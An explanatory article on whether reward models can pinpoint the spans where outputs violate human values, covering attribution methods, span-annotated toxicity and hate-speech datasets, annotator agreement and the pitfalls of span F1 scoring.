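# Can reward models locate exactly where an output violates human values?

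## What does it mean for a reward model to locate a violation?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's outputs by how well they meet human preferences or some stated standard. Developers use the scores to train language models, choose the best of several drafts and filter out bad ones. The usual score is a single number for a whole output. Localization means identifying which parts of the output make it objectionable. Some reward models are designed to do this, and researchers have found ways to extract locations from others. These locations are not necessarily correct, and "correct" can mean two quite different things.

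Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A span is a continuous stretch of text with a stated start and end. Take an invented case. Someone asks a chatbot why a sourdough loaf will not rise, and gets this reply:

> Your starter is probably too cold. Keep it near 25 degrees and feed it twice a day. Most people work this out in a week, but you are clearly too stupid to read a recipe. Try again with fresh flour on Saturday.

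The advice is sound. The insult takes up words 27 to 35 of 42, and most people asked to mark what is wrong with the reply would mark roughly that span.

### From human comparisons to a score

The usual kind of reward model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they have the language model write many new replies, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model, now called the policy model, to make high-scoring replies more likely.

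The fitting step mostly relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the chosen reply's score above the rejected one's. If the bread reply scores −1.8 and the same reply without the insult scores +2.1, the difference is 3.9, and σ(3.9) gives a 98 percent chance that a person would choose the polite version. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that probability. So a score of −1.8 means little unless it is compared with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

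The data record which output in each pair was chosen, but nobody marks the insult itself. The reward model has to learn the link between insults and rejection from a great many of these choices.

The same coarseness carries over into training the policy model. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup, in which the last token of the output receives the whole reward and every other token receives zero. The training algorithm then has to spread that reward back over the earlier tokens. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt and applies the result equally to every token, so it would penalize "25 degrees" as much as "stupid". *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query that was correct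 except for one wrong column. Because several rewards were combined into one signal, training credited the entire query, including the wrong column. An older algorithm, PPO, reduces the problem with a value function, a separate model that estimates how good each token was, but this requires training another large network.

Such training still works because good baking advice also appears in polite replies and the unfair penalties partly cancel. But averaging over thousands of replies doesn't show what was wrong with a particular one. A score of −1.8 could equally result from an insult, a dangerous oven temperature or irrelevance. People also struggle to give overall verdicts when an output mixes several faults. Wu, Hu and colleagues found that, on long answers to factual questions, a reward model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2 percent of the time, compared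 with 50 percent for guessing. A model trained to compare only how complete the answers were reached 70.9 percent.

### Finer answers and where they come from

More detailed scores for the bread reply might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the sentence scores add up to −1.8.

| Sentence | Score per sentence | Tokens that account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Your starter is probably too cold. | +0.6 | "cold" +0.5 |
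| Keep it near 25 degrees and feed it twice a day. | +0.9 | "25" +0.6 |
| Most people work this out in a week, but you are clearly too stupid to read a recipe. | −3.6 | "clearly" −0.4, "too" −0.3, "stupid" −2.9 |
| Try again with fresh flour on Saturday. | +0.3 | "fresh" +0.2 |

Neither column isolates the nine words. The sentence score also covers "Most people work this out in a week", which is harmless, and the token score singles out "stupid", which would be harmless in a complaint about an oven. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) similarly argues that, in training, sentence scores capture meaning and coherence while token scores capture local precision, so a method that uses only one misses what the other captures.

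We can't get such numbers reliably by reading an ordinary reward model's output after every token and taking the differences. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested seven such models on the first halves of paired replies. The half from the better reply scored higher only 48 to 60 percent of the time, close to chance, because training had constrained only the final output. Adding training terms that pull each intermediate output towards the final score raised the figure to between 58 and 89 percent, depending on the base model.

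However, each of the improved numbers is a forecast of the final score given the words so far, and a token's share is the amount by which it changes that forecast. "Clearly" has −0.4 in the table because an insult becomes more likely after "but you are clearly", although there is nothing wrong with the word itself. "To read a recipe" gets nothing because the forecast has already fallen by then, although a person would mark those four words as part of the insult.

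The same subtraction works on sentences. In their experiments on toxic text, Wu, Hu and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, a widely used classifier. Each new sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before the sentence was added minus the toxicity of the text with it included. If the third sentence raised the bread reply's toxicity from 0.02 to 0.81, that sentence's reward would be −0.79.

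Attribution starts from the finished text instead. It divides the score of the whole among the words of the input, usually by asking what would happen without each of them. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's share as the change in score when an empty padding token takes its place. If the bread reply scores −1.8 as written and +1.1 with "stupid" blanked out, the word's share is −2.9. Doing this literally takes one run of the reward model per token, so they estimate all the shares together from the gradient, the rate at which the score R changes with each token's numerical representation e:

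share of token i ≈ ∇R(e_i) · (e_i − e_empty).

The method was meant to improve training on mathematics, and it did. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, compared with 28.8 percent when only the final answer was rewarded. That improvement doesn't prove that the shares fall on the right tokens. The working version of the method discards the sign of each share, so in a bad step of a proof, a token that helped can be penalized as heavily as one that hurt. Keeping the sign should locate errors more accurately, but it gave worse training results. Most work on token-level rewards has the same aim of improving training, and a higher test score after training is weak evidence that the rewards locate errors correctly.

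Preference training can also produce token-level rewards without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the policy model directly on the chosen and rejected replies. The method relies on an identity, set out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that expresses the reward in terms of the trained policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, a reply's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, this implicit reward splits into one term per token. If training cut the probability of "stupid" after "clearly too" from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the logarithm of the ratio would be about −3.0, a large negative reward for that word.

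A more direct approach is to have people mark the bad passages and train the reward model to predict those marks. Wu, Hu and colleagues did this for answers to factual questions. Their annotators marked factual errors and irrelevant or repetitive passages, and the resulting reward models output +1 or −1 for each sentence or part of a sentence.

Finally, critic models describe an output's faults in words. For the bread reply, a critic might write, "'You are clearly too stupid to read a recipe' insults the user and adds nothing to the advice." *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents CriticGPT, a critic built at OpenAI to review computer code. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted section of the answer, so every objection has a location. It also sometimes reports bugs that do not exist.

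A related type, the generative reward model, writes a critique of two replies and then picks the better one. Developers commonly train it on whether its final choice is correct. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only two possible choices, an unreliable critique can easily lead to the right one, and the training then reinforces that critique too. For example, such a model could correctly reject the rude bread reply in favour of a polite one, but wrongly locate the fault in the temperature, on the ground that 25 degrees is too warm, rather than in the rudeness.

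### Plausible highlights and faithful ones

When a method highlights a span, we can ask whether people would have marked the same words and whether those words produced the score. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness, and complain that researchers often conflate them. Researchers measure plausibility by how much the highlighted words overlap with the words people marked, for instance using span F1. They typically measure faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words and seeing how much the score changes.

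Two imaginary reward models show how the properties come apart. Both give the bread reply −1.8.

Model A scores replies mostly by length, a familiar bias in this kind of training. Its highlights come from an add-on component that its developers trained on passages people had marked. The component highlights the nine insulting words, and every annotator would agree with that. But removing the insult lowers the score to −1.9 because the reply is shorter, while adding three sentences of friendly padding raises it to +1.0. The highlight is therefore plausible but unfaithful to how the model scores the reply.

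Model B learned from pairs in which the rejected reply often happened to end by telling the user to try again. Attribution highlights "Try again". Blanking out those two words raises the score to +1.7, while blanking out the insult hardly changes it. The highlight is faithful because those words did cause the low score, but it is implausible because no annotator would have marked them.

A is more dangerous than B. A's developers would conclude from the highlight that the model penalizes insults, then train a policy model that writes at length and is as rude as before. B's developers would see at once that something had gone wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same judgement about a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning may be the worst case, they argue. They also argue that human marks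 cannot test faithfulness, because marks record what a model should have responded to, and an explanation is needed just as much when the model is wrong.

Models like B are plausible. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten reward models rank single tokens as replies to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer, so they cannot all match the words people would mark as bad.

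Results on hate speech are similar but less consistent. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared small classifiers, not reward models, that highlight words as well as assign labels. On English posts, the classifier whose highlights best matched the human marks had an overlap of 0.681, and removing the highlighted words lowered its confidence by 0.406. Another had an overlap of only 0.504, but removing its highlighted words lowered its confidence more, by 0.479. On Portuguese comments, a single classifier had both the highest overlap and the largest fall in confidence. So a classifier can do well on both measures, but a good result on one does not establish a good result on the other. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) also found across six datasets that the words people marked were often not enough, by themselves, for a model to reach its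 usual prediction.

### How much of "human values" the tests cover

Testing plausibility requires texts in which people have marked the bad passages, and most such texts concern toxicity and hate speech. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) lists six collections with rationales, the words a person marked as the reason for a label such as "hateful". The largest has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and the others also draw on social media or online comments. People, not language models, wrote these texts, and the labels generally record that a post is hateful or offensive without naming the value it violates.

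Harm labels exist for model-written text, but they can be crude. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a study of how to stop harmful outputs midway, labels individual tokens using a grammatical rule that treats content words in harmful text as harmful and function words as harmless. In the bread reply, this rule would mark "week" and "recipe" as harmful along with "stupid".

Trager and colleagues tried to study values more directly by having annotators label 3,000 tweets in four languages with moral concerns from moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and highlight the words behind each label. Language models detected hate speech with an F1 of up to 0.836 but stayed below 0.35 on the moral categories. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are well behind today's, so the absolute figures are dated. The gap is still a reason not to assume that a model that detects hate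 speech well also identifies values well. The highlighted words also don't always show a violation. The tweet "No one should suffer just because they're different" is labelled "harm" because it mentions harm. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which marks moral language in German texts, likewise records where writers appeal to a value such as fairness, which they can do without violating it.

Factual error is the other area with marked passages, though *SHAM-Bench* (2026) counts only two earlier benchmarks with human-marked spans for more than one kind of task. This work is useful alongside the work on hate speech because truthfulness is a recognizable human value and the texts usually come from language models.

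Both areas mostly involve faults that sit in particular words, such as an insult or a wrong date. But a reply about home canning that leaves out the risk of botulism may contain no faulty word. Wu, Hu and colleagues ran into this problem with their annotators, who could mark irrelevance and factual errors as spans but could record missing information only against the whole answer. Flattery that builds up over several paragraphs, or advice that is fine for most readers but harmful to the one who asked, would be just as hard to mark. A high score on hateful posts is no evidence that a reward model could locate such faults.

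## What shows where a violation lies, and how far do people agree?

A plausibility test is only as good as the human annotations it uses, and those depend heavily on whom the researchers hired, what they asked annotators to mark and how they settled disagreements. Some respectable scores in this field look much weaker once one knows how the annotations were made.

### Who marked what

Much of the work on everyday rudeness uses Civil Comments, an archive of some two million comments that readers left on news sites. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) used part of it to build the ToxicSpans dataset, which they describe in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*. They kept the roughly 30,000 comments that at least half of an earlier group of raters had judged toxic, picked 11,000 at random and paid three crowd workers to mark each one. The workers highlighted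 anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. A worker who thought that none of the comment was toxic, or that all of it was, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. In the final version, a character counts as toxic if at least two of the three workers highlighted it. Marking the comments this way cost about three times as much as labelling whole comments.

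*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of ToxicSpans, made for SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. It has 10,629 posts from the same archive, some of which also appear in ToxicSpans. The organisers used the same majority rule and planned for seven raters per post, but some posts got only two. They told the raters that most earlier annotators had judged the comment toxic, and asked which parts were responsible. Most of the spans are single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most frequent.

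HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, has a narrower subject. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) found the posts by searching for listed abusive terms, which tilts the collection towards open abuse. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Where a majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified the label. These weren't always the workers who had labelled the post, so some were justifying other people's verdicts. On average they marked about 5.5 of a post's 23.4 tokens. Three words, all slurs or names of groups, appear in 30 percent of the hateful posts.

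HateBRXplain, a Portuguese counterpart, contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts marked. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) introduces a newer Brazilian dataset, HateBRMoralXplain. Its expert annotators also assigned moral categories and marked the words behind them, so its labels are closer to "human values" than plain hate labels are.

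None of these texts came from a language model. TRuST does contain some that did. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, pooled five older collections, ToxicSpans and HateXplain among them, and hired six students to label about 11,500 of the texts afresh. Only three were still available when it came to marking spans. The students had to imagine themselves in the targeted group, but also to call a text harmless if a harmless reading came easily to mind. One example in their instructions was "We need to ignore the needs of disabled people", with only "ignore" marked, a word that no list of slurs would contain. (Models labelled the other 287,000 or so texts in TRuST, so only the students' share can serve as an independent test.)

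The model-written texts in TRuST make up 40 percent of the test set and come from an older collection called ToxiGen. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote them in response to prompts designed to produce both toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. They are very different from an insult within an assistant's explanation of sourdough.

*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering chatbots, but it marks users' prompts rather than chatbots' replies. It contains 6,011 prompts, about 12 percent of which a language model paraphrased from other prompts to fill out rare categories. People marked the spans in the first 1,000 prompts. For the rest, a language model proposed spans and people corrected them, so the marks may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

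The marks in REMEDy are unusually detailed, and one marked span can contain another. In "Explain how to steal from a church", the annotators label "steal from a church" as a crime and "church" as its target. They also mark phrases that only look dangerous, such as "kill the lights", as harmless. Piano and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on the full set of marks, and it correctly accepted 82 percent of a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts. Without the harmless marks in its training, it accepted 64 percent.

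None of these collections consists of a chatbot's replies to ordinary questions. The closest is the set of long factual answers that Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark.

### How closely the marks agree

Raw agreement is misleading here, because most words in a post are harmless and nobody marks them. Researchers therefore correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

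κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Identical marks give 1, and marks that agree no better than chance give 0.

Suppose one annotator marks all nine insulting words in the rude bread reply and another marks only "stupid". They agree on 34 of the 42 words, or 81 percent. But if they had placed the same number of marks at random, they would still have agreed on 77 percent, because both would have left most words unmarked. Kappa is therefore only 0.16. Now suppose the insult is much longer, and one annotator marks 25 words while the other marks 17 of those 25. They still disagree on eight words and agree on 81 percent, but chance agreement falls to 48 percent and kappa rises to 0.63. The same eight-word disagreement thus gives a much lower kappa when the spans are short. Spans in ToxicSpans are very short, averaging seven characters in posts that average 208.

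Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five workers mark each of 87 ToxicSpans posts and measured their agreement with kappa, calculated over characters rather than words. Kappa averaged 0.65 on the 31 posts that all five workers found toxic, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority found toxic, and 0.48 on all 87. Part of that drop comes from how kappa is calculated, because when one worker marks a word and another marks nothing, kappa for that pair is zero, however short the word. Workers who agree that a post is toxic agree moderately well on where the toxicity is, and much of the remaining disagreement is about whether there is anything to mark. For the SemEval version of the dataset, kappa was 0.61 on 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 in later samples of up to 1,000.

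Other projects use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It has the same scale as kappa but works with any number of annotators, and researchers can choose how to count partial matches. In the TRuST figure of 0.55, for example, disagreement counts as milder when one annotator's words all lie within another's than when the two sets merely overlap. Muscato and colleagues report an alpha on the highlighted words of 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain. They also report that, of the words marked by at least one of two annotators, both marked about 35 percent in HateXplain and 67 percent in HateBRXplain.

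| Collection | Texts | Who marked the spans | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicSpans | 11,035 comments on news sites | 3 crowd workers per post | kappa 0.48 to 0.65 |
| SemEval-2021 | 10,629 comments on news sites | 2 to 7 crowd workers per post | kappa 0.61 |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab | 2 or 3 crowd workers per post | alpha 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 7,000 Instagram comments | 2 experts | alpha 0.62 |
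| TRuST | 11,498 texts, some by GPT-3 | 3 trained students | alpha 0.55 |
| REMEDy | 6,011 user prompts, 12 percent paraphrased by a model | people, later correcting a model's drafts | none reported |
| ToxiSpanSE | 3,757 code-review comments | 2 annotators | alpha 0.81 |

The last row stands out. In *ToxiSpanSE*, Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) studied comments that programmers leave on one another's code, such as "Yeah that sucked, fixed done", where the marked word is "sucked". They avoided kappa because they considered it poorly suited to spans that partly overlap. But their alpha compares two annotators word by word, which gives a value close to kappa, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why this row differs from the others.

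Some of the higher agreement comes from pooling all 84,951 words into one calculation. If only one annotator marked anything in a comment, pooling adds a few mismatched words, whereas the ToxicSpans method scores the comment as zero, which lowers the average. The rest probably comes from the setting. Two people applied one detailed rubric to one narrow kind of text, which is much easier than asking strangers what is unreasonable in a political argument. Even so, the two annotators differed at least partly on 928 comments, about a quarter, and resolved those by discussion.

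Crowd projects settle such cases by vote, and the vote can be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a new classifier that disagreed with the official labels on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers reread those 597 and found problems with 335, including posts labelled "normal" that contained derogatory language about a group. Because they reread only the disagreements, their count can't be used to estimate the error rate in the whole collection. But a highlight is meant to justify a label, so matching the highlight doesn't count as success if the label is wrong. Contestants at SemEval also found errors in the spans: toxic words that the raters had missed, harmless words that they had marked, and posts where they had marked an insult the first time but not the second.

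### Span F1 and the system that never marks anything

The usual score for a highlight is span F1. It combines precision, the share of the system's highlighted characters that people also marked, with recall, the share of people's marked characters that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If people marked "idiot" and the system marks "an idiot", five of the system's eight highlighted characters, including the space, are right. Precision is 5/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.77. One real SemEval post reads "Youre an idiot." and the official span is just "idiot". A system that highlighted everything up to the full stop would get an F1 of 0.53, though many people would consider that answer better. Marking too little also lowers the score. Many SemEval systems left small words unmarked, and a system that marks only "piece" and "crap" when the official span is "piece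 of crap" gets 0.82.

Scores therefore depend heavily on how much text annotators tend to mark. REMEDy's annotators mark whole phrases, while HateXplain's often mark single words. Piano and colleagues tested a REMEDy-trained model on HateXplain, measuring overlap as a share of all the words marked by either the model or the annotators. The model recovered 70 percent of the marked passages when a match required an overlap of at least half, and 95 percent when it required only a tenth. The model mostly marked the right place but included too much by HateXplain's standards.

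Disagreement among people also affects how to interpret a high F1. The 35 percent overlap between two annotators in HateXplain corresponds to an F1 of about 0.52, so a model that scored 0.7 against one annotator would match that person better than a second annotator typically does. Matching the majority is easier because voting removes the most unusual marks, but a score close to 1 would still be suspicious.

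Posts without any marked span need a separate rule, because recall would divide by zero. On both ToxicSpans and SemEval, a system gets 1 for such a post if it also marks nothing, and 0 if it marks anything. The final score is the average over posts.

A system that never marks anything gets 1 on every post with no agreed span and 0 on all the others, so its score is the share of posts with no agreed span. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) puts this share at 19.7 percent in the SemEval test set. In ToxicSpans it is about 5,000 posts in 11,000, or 45 percent, though the same paper elsewhere gives a more exact figure of 48.7 percent. The system would therefore score between 45 and 49 percent on ToxicSpans, which is higher than the 41.0 scored by one of the published baselines, which marks every word that appeared inside a toxic span in the training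 data.

It also makes the better scores hard to read. Write e for the share of posts with no span, b for the fraction of those that the system correctly leaves blank, and m for its average F1 on the posts that do have spans. Then

score = e × b + (1 − e) × m.

The best model on ToxicSpans scored 63.0 percent. Because 48.7 percent of the posts had no marked spans, a model could get that score in two ways. It could mark nothing in any of those posts and average an F1 of only 28 percent on the rest. Or it could match the marked spans exactly wherever there were any, but leave blank only 24 percent of the posts that had none. A moderator might be happy with the second model but would have little use for the first.

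The range is narrower on SemEval. The winner's 70.8 percent implies an F1 of between 64 and 88 percent on posts with spans. The actual figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because many teams reported that their systems tended to mark something in every post and did extremely badly on posts with no span. This may be because only 6.1 percent of the training posts had no span, so a system could learn that a toxic post nearly always contains something to mark. Posts with no span were three times as common in the test set.

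It would be more informative to report b and m separately. Schouten and colleagues did something similar by adding harmless posts, in which nothing should be marked. In one setting, BERT, a small language model they had trained to mark toxic spans, left only 12 percent of HateXplain's harmless posts unmarked. That rate matters more than F1 for anyone who wants to use a reward model's highlights to find faults in mostly decent replies.

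### Why so many toxic posts have no agreed span

Earlier raters had judged every post in ToxicSpans toxic, yet nearly half have no span that annotators agreed on. Some of these posts express contempt without using contemptuous words. One reads "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture." Deleting "Portlanders" or "ruining" would not fix it. Sarcasm poses the same problem, because an insult phrased as praise contains only words of praise.

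The meaning of other comments depends on what came before. "And how did that work out in 1945?" might be a fair question under one article and a vicious remark under another. TRuST handles this by having annotators judge each text on its own, without knowing the speaker or the audience.

But subtlety doesn't explain many of the blanks. "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" is plainly abusive, yet it has no official span in the SemEval data. The majority rule can easily produce this result. If one of three raters marks "despicable", another marks "piece of trash" and the third ticks the box for a wholly toxic comment, no character gets two votes, so the comment ends up with no span.

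Often the annotators don't find the post toxic. Of the 87 ToxicSpans posts that five workers checked, 36 (41 percent) were judged toxic by fewer than three workers. That share is not far below the share of blanks in the whole collection. The sample is small and had five workers per post instead of three, but it suggests that most blanks come from disagreement about whether the post is toxic, and a minority from toxicity that is hard to locate.

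The other collections also suggest that the ToxicSpans figure mostly reflects the marking rules, rather than the share of toxicity that has no location. Only about 3 percent of the toxic posts in HateXplain have no agreed span, judging by Schouten and colleagues' figures. In SemEval, which draws on the same archive as ToxicSpans, the share is between 6 and 20 percent, depending on the part. In TRuST, annotators could mark an entire sentence as the span, and they did so in a third of cases.

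The same highlight can be wrong under one set of annotation rules and right under another. Suppose a system highlights the whole comment about Portlanders. It would score 0 on ToxicSpans, because the official span is empty. Under the TRuST rules, an annotator who found the comment toxic could have marked the entire sentence, and the highlight would then get full marks.

Some of the blanks still reflect a real limit. Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran their best span detector on another set of 2,778 toxic comments, and it found something to highlight in 1,354. A classifier that scores whole texts gave those comments an average toxicity of 0.94 and the rest 0.80, which is still high. So a model can give a text a fairly high toxicity score even when a good span detector finds nothing in it to highlight.

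### Keeping every annotator's marks

Majority voting discards information about how much annotators disagreed. Researchers can keep it by recording the share of annotators who marked each word. Muscato and colleagues call this a soft rationale, as opposed to the hard rationale that a majority vote produces. A third option, the union, keeps every word that any annotator marked.

They print a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of immigration. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and the third labelled it offensive. These are the words they marked:

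| Word | Annotators who marked it | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| illegal, liberal | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 |

The majority vote removes "idiot", the only ordinary insult in the list. The annotator who called the post offensive marked that word, while the two who called it hate speech marked words about groups and politics, so each choice fits the label given. Highlighting "idiot" would lower a system's precision against the hard rationale, but the soft rationale still reflects the third of annotators who marked it.

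Soft rationales need a different score, because there is no longer a fixed set of right words. One common method checks how well the system ranks words, so that the ones people marked come above the ones they left alone. In training, a model can learn the shares directly. Mathew and colleagues did a version of this in 2020. They averaged the annotators' marks into a value m for each word and turned the values into weights that sum to 1:

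weight of word i = exp(m_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(m_j / τ).

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the weights favour marked words. In a 23-word post where everyone marked the same five words, those words get 43 percent of the total weight when τ is 1 and 98 percent when τ is 0.2. The researchers tuned τ for the best results, so the weights their model learned from reflect that tuning as well as the votes.

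Training on soft rationales helps in some cases. In Muscato and colleagues' experiments with one family of classifiers, the best soft version ranked HateXplain's marked words better than the version trained on majority votes, scoring 0.798 against 0.753, where 1 is perfect. On HateBRXplain, where the annotators agreed more, the majority version scored slightly higher, at 0.831 against 0.814.

With three annotators, a share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and a third may reflect a thoughtful minority view or an annotation mistake. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell real disagreement from error. Still, keeping the individual marks takes no extra annotation work once people have made them. Pavlopoulos and colleagues released every rater's spans for ToxicSpans, partly because a majority of crowd workers can outvote the minorities that abuse tends to target.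 Anyone can therefore recover the span in a case like "despicable piece of trash".

### Violations with nothing to mark

Soft rationales can't help with omissions like the missing botulism warning in the canning reply, and the scoring rules work badly for them. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what to do about back pain. The reply recommends the usual dose of ibuprofen and never mentions that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

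An annotator might mark "ibuprofen", the sentence about the dose (because the warning belonged there), the entire reply, or nothing. With three annotators, the majority rule could well leave no text marked. Span F1 would then give a perfect score to a model that missed the problem and flagged nothing, and zero to one that flagged "ibuprofen". Even a highlight over the whole reply would not include the missing warning, whereas the contempt in the comment about Portlanders is at least somewhere in the text, so a highlight over the whole sentence covers it.

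A fault can also lie partly in an earlier turn of the conversation. Piano and colleagues tested their models on CoSafe, a set of 1,400 conversations in which the last request looks harmless until the reader works out what "it" or "them" refers to. A benchmark that only allows spans in the last message can't mark the earlier words that make the request harmful. The same problem would arise with a reply of "Yes, that's fine" to someone who has just described a dangerous plan.

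One partial remedy is to ask where something should be added, which for the warfarin reply is straight after the word "ibuprofen". This works when there is one obvious repair, but less well when the reply should have asked a question first or declined altogether. The other remedy is to record such faults against the whole reply, as Wu, Hu and colleagues did with missing information, and to score them separately from the spans. ToxicSpans already records whole-post verdicts of this kind in tick-boxes, but its scoring rule ignores them. A benchmark that counted them could treat a failure to flag the warfarin reply as a miss.

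## Does a score for the whole text reveal which words caused it?

Marked passages are expensive to collect, and very few exist for chatbots' replies, whereas labels and preferences for whole texts are plentiful. If attribution could find faults using a model trained only on whole-text labels or preferences, nobody would have to mark passages. In 2021 and 2022 tests on toxic comments, the best attributions matched people's marks far better than chance, but in the 2021 test a simple list of words taken from marked passages did better still. There is hardly any evidence on whether attribution works for reward models trained on preferences.

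### Five ways to divide a score

Suppose a classifier gives the comment "You stupid idiot" a toxicity of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can also score the comment with some of the words blanked out. These scores are invented:

| Words left in | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0 |
| You | 0.0 |
| stupid | 0.6 |
| idiot | 0.8 |
| You stupid | 0.7 |
| You idiot | 0.8 |
| stupid idiot | 0.8 |
| You stupid idiot | 0.9 |

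Word deletion removes one word at a time and treats the fall in the score as that word's share. Removing "idiot" lowers the score by 0.2, while removing either "You" or "stupid" lowers it by 0.1. "Stupid" gets the same share as "You" because "idiot" keeps the score high without it. The shares add up to only 0.4, less than half of the score. The same thing happens whenever a text contains two faults and either would be enough for a high score by itself.

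Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the words to a blank text in every possible order. Each word's share is the average amount by which it raises the score when it arrives. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, give the formula for a text of N words:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those words are left in. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i. Three words have six orders:

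| Order of arrival | You | stupid | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, stupid, idiot | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| You, idiot, stupid | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| stupid, You, idiot | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| stupid, idiot, You | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| idiot, You, stupid | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| idiot, stupid, You | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Now both insults stand out, and the shares add up to 0.9. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full text's score and a blank text's score. They are the only shares that do this and also follow a few other reasonable rules, such as giving equal shares to words that contribute equally and none to a word that never changes the score.

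The drawback is the amount of computation. A text of N words has 2^N blanked-out versions, or about 4.4 trillion for the 42-word bread reply, so SHAP, the usual software for this job, estimates the values instead of scoring every version. Cao and colleagues use a variant of SHAP that treats phrases as blocks, so the number of versions to score grows only with the square of N.

LIME also scores many blanked-out copies of the text, but then fits a simple formula to the results. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, write it as

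g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_N z_N,

where z_i is 1 if word i is left in and 0 if it is blanked out. The fitted φ_i are the words' shares. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If all eight versions of "You stupid idiot" count equally, the fitted shares happen to be the same as the Shapley values, with a constant φ_0 of 0.125. The formula then predicts 1.025 for the whole comment instead of 0.9, because the two insults overlap and a sum can't represent that. With one particular choice of weights, the fitted shares are always the Shapley values, and SHAP can use this as a way of estimating them.

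Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model. The method starts with a blank text and moves in small steps towards the real one, not by adding words but by gradually changing the numbers that represent them. At each step it measures how fast the score is changing. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, define the share of word j as

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x̃_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + α(x − x̃)) / ∂x_j dα,

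where f is the score, x the real text, x̃ the blank one, and α the distance travelled between them, from 0 to 1. Each word has many such numbers, and adding up their results gives its share.

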